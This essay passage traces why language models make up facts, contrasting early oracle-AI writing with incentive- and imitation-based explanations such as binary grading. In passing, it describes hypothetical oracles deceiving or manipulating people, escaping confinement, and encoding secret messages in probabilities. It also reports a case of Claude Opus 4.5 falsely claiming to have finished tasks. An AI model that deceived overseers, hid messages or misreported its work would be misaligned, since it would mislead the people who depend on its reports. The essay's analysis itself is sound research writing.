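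The model's inability to recognize a guess is a better explanation for the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. The internal state that produces this answer is so similar to the one that produces recall that the model has little basis for distinguishing the answer from a correct one.

The case for calling a made-up answer a bluff is stronger when the question is about Brenda Johnston's birthplace. Llama 3 8B represents such cases differently from facts it has learned, and after suitable training it usually declines to answer. But bluffing also implies an aim, such as earning a mark or pleasing the user, and signs that the model lacks the answer are not evidence of one. To lie strategically, the model would also have to represent where she was really born.

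## Why early analyses of oracle AI expected lying

Before modern chatbots, people who wrote about question-answering AI mostly assumed that the system would have the right answer, and worried about whether it would tell us.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, gave the subject its main academic treatment. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Their reason for expecting false answers runs roughly as follows:

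1. The oracle is at least as capable as a human being.
2. It may have preferences about how the world should be.
3. It chooses its answers for their effects.
4. So if it gives a false answer, it has chosen to, because the falsehood serves its preferences better than the truth would.

Suppose an oracle prefers a world with more computers in it. An engineer asks which of two power stations would be cheaper to build. The oracle works out that the northern one would be, but also that if the southern one is built, someone will put a data centre next to it, so it answers "the southern one". The engineer can't easily catch the lie because he doesn't know the answer himself. To deceive him this way, the oracle has to know the right answer and predict what he will do with the wrong one.

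Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, makes the same point about an oracle that might "subtly manipulate us into promoting its own hidden agenda". He also allows for an oracle that is a tool without goals, as Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 15*, a summary for a reading group on the book.

Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, asks readers to picture the oracle as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together at high speed. He then asks whether we couldn't talk or trick our way out of confinement if we were in its place. This makes the danger vivid, but it partly assumes its conclusion, because a reader who imagines being the oracle imagines someone who has plans and knows the answers.

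### What changes when the oracle is a text model

The assumption about capability is the least affected, because current models do better than most people at many tasks. But a capable model can still lack information. Armstrong argues that an oracle could deduce huge amounts from any question we ask it, but it could not deduce the date from the words "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" alone.

The assumption about preferences is harder to apply to a base model. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who worked on AI risk at a charity then called the Singularity Institute, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that any oracle must have something like a goal. He was responding to people who thought that a machine that only answers questions wouldn't need goals. He replied that it has to pick its answer from an enormous number of possible responses, and that something has to steer it there. When someone asks us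 the time and we say "7:30", we don't feel that we want anything, but only because we don't notice the wanting and the skill behind the answer.

He was right that useful answers require powerful optimisation. For a base model, though, most of that optimisation happens before anyone asks a question. Pretraining lowers the model's log loss, which doesn't depend on what a reader does after reading the text.

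The sampling program also doesn't compare the effects of printing "15 June" with those of printing "3 October". So a made-up birthday from a base model is not chosen for its effects, and without that choice the false answer is not a lie.

A language model's output also isn't a report of what the model believes. Scott Alexander retells a story about a user who asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. In Alexander's explanation, GPT had first been trying only to complete a text about the question, not to answer it. If the output were a report of the model's beliefs, mentioning a cleverer speaker should not have improved it.

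Part of the 2012 argument applies again once a model is post-trained. A developer who rewards a model for its answers selects them for an effect, the grade they receive. But this selection can happen entirely during training, and a model can learn to give an answer that might earn a good grade without knowing the right one. Such a guess is in a sense selected for its effect, but it isn't a strategic lie.

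Some writers have argued that a good enough imitator of human text would acquire dangerous goals anyway. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, the earliest from Yudkowsky in 2008, and argue that all six fail. If they are mistaken, the 2012 argument may apply to some future text model, but it would still be an unlikely explanation for why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person.

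### The oracle that answers "undetermined"

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom came close to a different account in their 2012 paper. They treat accuracy as a separate difficulty and warn that an oracle tuned too far towards truthfulness would answer "undetermined" to nearly everything, because it would rarely be certain enough to say anything else.

This is the trade-off between errors and abstentions that examiners face. Suppose we ask an oracle 100 questions. On 40 of them its best answer is 99.9% likely to be right, on 30 it is 90% likely, and on the other 30 it is no better than a coin toss. A right answer earns 1 point and "undetermined" earns nothing. An oracle that follows the scoring rule will behave like this:

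| Points deducted per error | Answers if at least this sure | Questions answered | "Undetermined" | False answers expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | any chance at all | 100 | 0 | 18 |
| 3 | 75% | 70 | 30 | 3 |
| 99 | 99% | 40 | 60 | 0.04 |
| 9,999 | 99.99% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described the oracle in the bottom row. The top row shows the same oracle with no penalty, so it answers every question, including those on which it has no idea. Armstrong and his colleagues had little reason to consider that case if they assumed that people who build an oracle would err on the side of truthfulness. But most of the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025 had no penalty, as in the top row.

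They also suggest that the oracle could report probabilities. This would have done much to prevent fabrication, since an answer like "15 June, with a probability of 0.3%" misleads nobody. Thirteen years later, Damani and colleagues trained a model to do something similar.

Armstrong returns to both ideas in 2013, this time to limit how much the oracle can communicate. If it can only say "yes", "no" or "undetermined", it will take longer to persuade anyone. Letting it state a probability to three significant figures increases the risk, because the extra digits leave more room for a secret message. He therefore treats the stated probability as a security problem, although it is the one feature that would have let a user see that the oracle was guessing.

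### Learning from test questions

The 2012 paper also comes close when it discusses training the oracle on test questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom note that the oracle might learn to give the answer most likely to please instead of the true one. The two are hard to tell apart during training. If the examiner knows that the capital of France is Paris, then "Paris" is both the true answer and the pleasing one, and we can't tell from a good mark which kind of answer the oracle has learned to give.

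A natural next question would have been what pleases an examiner when the oracle doesn't know the answer. A plausible guess will please the examiner some of the time, while "undetermined" may never do so.

In a 2013 passage on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Armstrong comes close to the incentive explanation. He writes that an oracle trained this way will learn that "certain specific responses increase the likelihood of reward". He then describes the danger that the oracle will build a detailed model of the people who give the rewards and become skilled at social engineering. He does not mention the more mundane possibility that it will learn that answering earns more reward than not answering.

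His methods for catching an oracle that lies would have worked well on one that guesses. He proposes asking the same question of several different oracles that can't communicate. A lie succeeds only if they all tell the same lie, so they may have to tell the truth. Bostrom suggests something similar in *Superintelligence*, with several oracles that run on different code.

Oracles with a common aim might still choose the same lie, but oracles that are only guessing have no such reason to agree. If three oracles each invent a birthday at random, the chance that all three agree is about 1 in 133,000. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check applies the same idea to two answers from one model. Both checks fail when the answers come from the same learned misconception.

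Armstrong also proposes checking a random sample of the oracle's answers to questions that people could solve themselves given enough time. He insists on choosing the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could tell which questions were tests might behave differently on them. If the oracle made up 30% of its answers, checking 1,000 of them would estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points. The check measures how often the oracle is wrong without assuming why, so it would have revealed fabrication to someone looking for treachery.

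### A tool that shows its scores

Some people objected to the picture of a scheming oracle at the time. Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom seemed to assume that an oracle is "an agent trapped in a box". He thought that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one. He distinguished agents from tools. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user a summary of the calculation. The tool has no instruction to maximise anything, so he saw no reason for it to deceive anyone.

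Karnofsky did expect a tool to make mistakes. It might misinterpret a question, score the options badly and rank the wrong one first. This is closer to fabrication than anything in the 2012 paper, because the tool could give a false answer without any motive for doing so.

Karnofsky didn't foresee that the tool would leave out its scores. One of his examples is Watson, the IBM program that had won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before, which he points out can display its top candidate answers with a score for each. For Kalai's birthday, a display like that would list many dates, each with a score of about 0.3%, and nobody would take the top one for a fact. A chatbot gives one date in a complete sentence, without a score, so the problem arises in what Karnofsky calls the summary.

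Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, attacked the same step for a different reason. He argued that "show the user the plan" sounds safe only when stated in English. A programmer would have to write something closer to "model the user, predict how well the user's beliefs will match reality, and select an explanation on that basis". Such a program chooses its words for their effect on the user, which was the assumption Karnofsky had tried to remove.

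Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The machine replies that he can't, that he will die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky adds that if the program were scored on how good the outcome is, by its own definition of good, it might tell people false things that lead them to that outcome.

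Karnofsky's guess was better for made-up facts, since most of these errors don't require deception. But Yudkowsky was right to distrust the reporting step, because a chatbot's summary leaves out how unsure the model was.

Yudkowsky's own method might have led him to the rewarded-guessing explanation. He asks people who propose a safe design to write down the mathematics, and offers to show a neutral judge how it would go wrong. "One point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply" is a very clear specification, and a judge would need a minute or two to see that it rewards guessing. But nobody in the exchange proposed building an oracle by scoring its answers this way.

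### Early ideas about predictors and imitators

A few people did describe something like a base model. *oracle ai*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, describes a "Predictor", which takes in data and produces a probability distribution over future data. The dangers it lists are that a predictor might pursue its own goals and might influence people through its predictions. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* expected a "forecasting oracle", which predicts what it will see next, to come before one that answers questions. He added that asking such a machine a question would not be trivial, as GPT-3's users found when they began writing prompts. Neither the entry nor the commenter discusses what would happen if someone sampled one continuation from the predictor and read it as an answer.

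*Against mimicry*, by Paul Christiano, who later worked on language models at OpenAI, considers a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and does that. This seems safe because the AI never does anything the user wouldn't, but the AI may not be able to do what the user does.

Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks, succeeding 95% of the time in about 3 seconds and knocking the pile over the other 5%. A robot that learns from her can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock the pile over just as she does. He argues that, under many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates her best by failing every time, because she never takes 10 seconds to succeed.

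The same reasoning applies to birthdays. Suppose a writer gives the right date 95% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 5%, and the model has no idea of the date. To match the writer as often as possible, the model should always say "I don't know", which matches her 5% of the time. A model that gives random dates in 95% of its replies and abstains in the rest matches her only about 0.5% of the time. By this measure, an imitator that knows less than the writer abstains too often, like the robot that always fails.

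Log loss reverses the ranking because the writer usually gives a date. The model that gives random dates has the lowest expected loss it can achieve without learning more.

Christiano also mentions the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions that depends on the order in which they are compared. In one order, it mainly penalises the imitator for doing what the person never does, which favours the robot that always fails. In the other order, which corresponds to maximum likelihood, it mainly penalises the imitator for giving a low probability to what the person does. Christiano correctly foresaw that imitation goes wrong when the imitator is less able than the person. Anyone could see the failure he described, but a text model's wrong answers look like the writer's correct ones.

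His diagnosis still applies to language models. He says we want the robot to succeed slowly, which the person never demonstrates. Similarly, we want the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but the obituary writer knew the fact and wrote it down, so the model has no example of that answer to imitate.

In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu took up a different problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report about an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. They want to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what the AI knows. If they train it on questions that people can check, it may learn to report either what the AI knows or what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers until a thief fools the cameras. The second kind then says the diamond is safe, because a person watching would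 believe that.

The report works out in detail the old worry that a machine will give whatever answer pleases people. In a large departure from the 2012 analysis, the reporter can give a false answer without having a hidden agenda. The report still assumes that the machine knows more than its questioners. Gao's essay on behaviour cloning, from the same year, starts from people who know more than the machine, which is when a model invents a birthday.

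### Researchers who saw fabrication in working systems

Most of the people who first described fabrication noticed it while reading the output of models they had trained, not while thinking about superintelligence. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Andrej Karpathy trained a small network to continue Wikipedia text one character at a time. It produced a web address that looked real, and he remarked that the address didn't exist and the model had hallucinated it.

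Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that imitation was already a dominant way to train machine-learning systems, although people seldom called it imitation. One of his examples was machine translation, in which programs copy human translators. Translation researchers soon wrote about programs that made things up.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles tested translation programs on kinds of text that the programs had not been trained on. A program trained on translations of the Koran rendered the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls". The translation is good English and suits the Koran, but it has little to do with the German. Koehn and Knowles concluded that such programs can give up accuracy entirely for fluency. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Katherine Lee and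 colleagues showed that adding a single word to the source text could make a program produce a translation unrelated to the source.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), by Anna Rohrbach and colleagues, reports a similar problem in programs that caption photographs. It found that the programs named objects that were not in the picture. Programs that did this more often tended to make errors that fitted the caption's wording better than the photograph. The programs with the best scores on the standard tests did not always hallucinate least. So the paper already contained both parts of the present argument, that habits learned from text produced the false statements and that the usual scores didn't reflect them.

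*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Joshua Maynez and colleagues, 2020) studied programs that summarise news articles. The programs learned from BBC articles, with each article's opening sentence used as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains a name or detail that appears nowhere else in the article, so the programs learned to include such details too. Since they lacked the journalist's knowledge, they made the details up. Gao made a similar argument a year later.

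Unlike anyone thinking about oracles, these researchers could compare a program's output with the source sentence, photograph or article. But their programs could not abstain. A captioning program has to write a caption, so nobody could have learned from it whether grading discourages "I don't know".

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, connected the two lines of thought. It uses "lies", in quotation marks, for falsehoods that something has actively selected for, whether or not the system intends to deceive. It also proposes holding AI systems responsible for "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to tell were too likely to be false. A made-up birthday fits this second description well. The standard doesn't require finding out what the system believes or wants, so it avoids the assumptions that led writers on oracles to expect lying.

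### What a theorist could have predicted in 2012

Someone who wanted to predict fabrication in 2012 could have started from the exam hall. Chow had worked out when a machine should reject an input in 1970. American students taking the SAT, the main college entrance exam, lost a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, which makes a blind guess worth exactly nothing on average:

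1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0

If our theorist had applied this rule to an oracle trained on test questions, she would have asked how many points the oracle gets for answering "undetermined". If it gets none and loses none for a wrong answer, it will learn to guess. She might also have noticed that a small penalty would be enough to discourage the wildest guesses. A blind guess at a birthday is right one time in 365, so deducting more than 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer would make guessing score worse on average than "undetermined". For a yes-or-no question, where a blind guess is right half the time, the deduction would have to be more than a whole point.

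She even had a working example in IBM's Watson. Contestants on *Jeopardy!* lose money for a wrong answer, and IBM's engineers had Watson press the buzzer only when it was confident enough in its best answer. In its televised match, Watson abstained when its confidence was too low. But in the final round of the same match, where every contestant has to write an answer, it guessed. Asked for an American city, it wrote "What is Toronto?????", with the question marks added to show its low confidence.

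The theorist would have been right about the main point, that a system will answer when it could have abstained, but wrong about several others. She would probably have expected the oracle to flag doubtful answers, as Watson did with question marks, because an exam gives no extra credit for sounding sure. She would have expected it to give its single best guess every time, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person. She would also have expected a system that nobody had graded not to guess at all, but the Pythia base models made things up freely.

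She would also have expected an oracle to stop guessing once someone told it about the penalty. But in a February 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues, all four models kept answering until their scores fell below zero.

Some of these writers favoured a yes-or-no format, which would have hidden much of the problem of made-up answers from her. A wrong "yes" is an error, but it contains no invented dissertation title or date. To foresee invented details like these, she would have had to imagine an oracle that learned to write by predicting what people write.

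This would have been hard to foresee, even though programs that generated text this way already existed. In 2011, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues gave one the words "The meaning of life is", and it continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction". A person reading that would hardly have expected later programs of this kind to answer questions for millions of people, or to make false statements that were hard to spot.

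### The case for worrying about lies

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom could fairly reply that they were writing about superintelligence, not chatbots. A more capable system should have fewer gaps in its knowledge, so guessing should matter less as AI improves. Lying should matter more, because a lie is harder to catch when the liar is cleverer than the person it deceives. Compared with the nuisance of a chatbot inventing a birthday, an oracle that gets people to build something dangerous for it could be a catastrophe, so it makes sense to write about that risk first.

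The reply is mostly right, but even a very intelligent system would not know some things, such as the pets' birthdays in OpenAI's example. People would also ask a superintelligent oracle harder questions than they ask a chatbot, and they would find its guesses harder to check.

The behavior of recent models also gives some support to the older worry. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had falsely claimed to have finished tasks. These claims made its work look better than it was, and the model could have checked them. They resemble what Armstrong feared much more than an invented acronym does, although Greenblatt doesn't call them deliberate lies.

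We should also be careful about calling the exam rule obvious. Karnofsky thought tool AI was such a natural idea that he counted the Singularity Institute's silence about it against the institute. Yudkowsky answered with a long list of people who had thought seriously about AI, from John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky to Isaac Asimov, none of whom had come up with tool AI as the solution. An idea seems obvious once you have it, so anyone who has read about binary grading will find it easy to see in a paper from 2012.

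Still, rewarded guessing was easier to foresee than the explanation based on next-token prediction. Armstrong writes that it is very hard to predict, even in the broadest sense, which approach to AI will succeed, so he looks for problems that would arise in many different designs. That method could not have drawn on facts about log loss or obituaries. But the rule about guessing holds for any system that people train on graded answers, whatever its design, so it was the kind of problem he was looking for.
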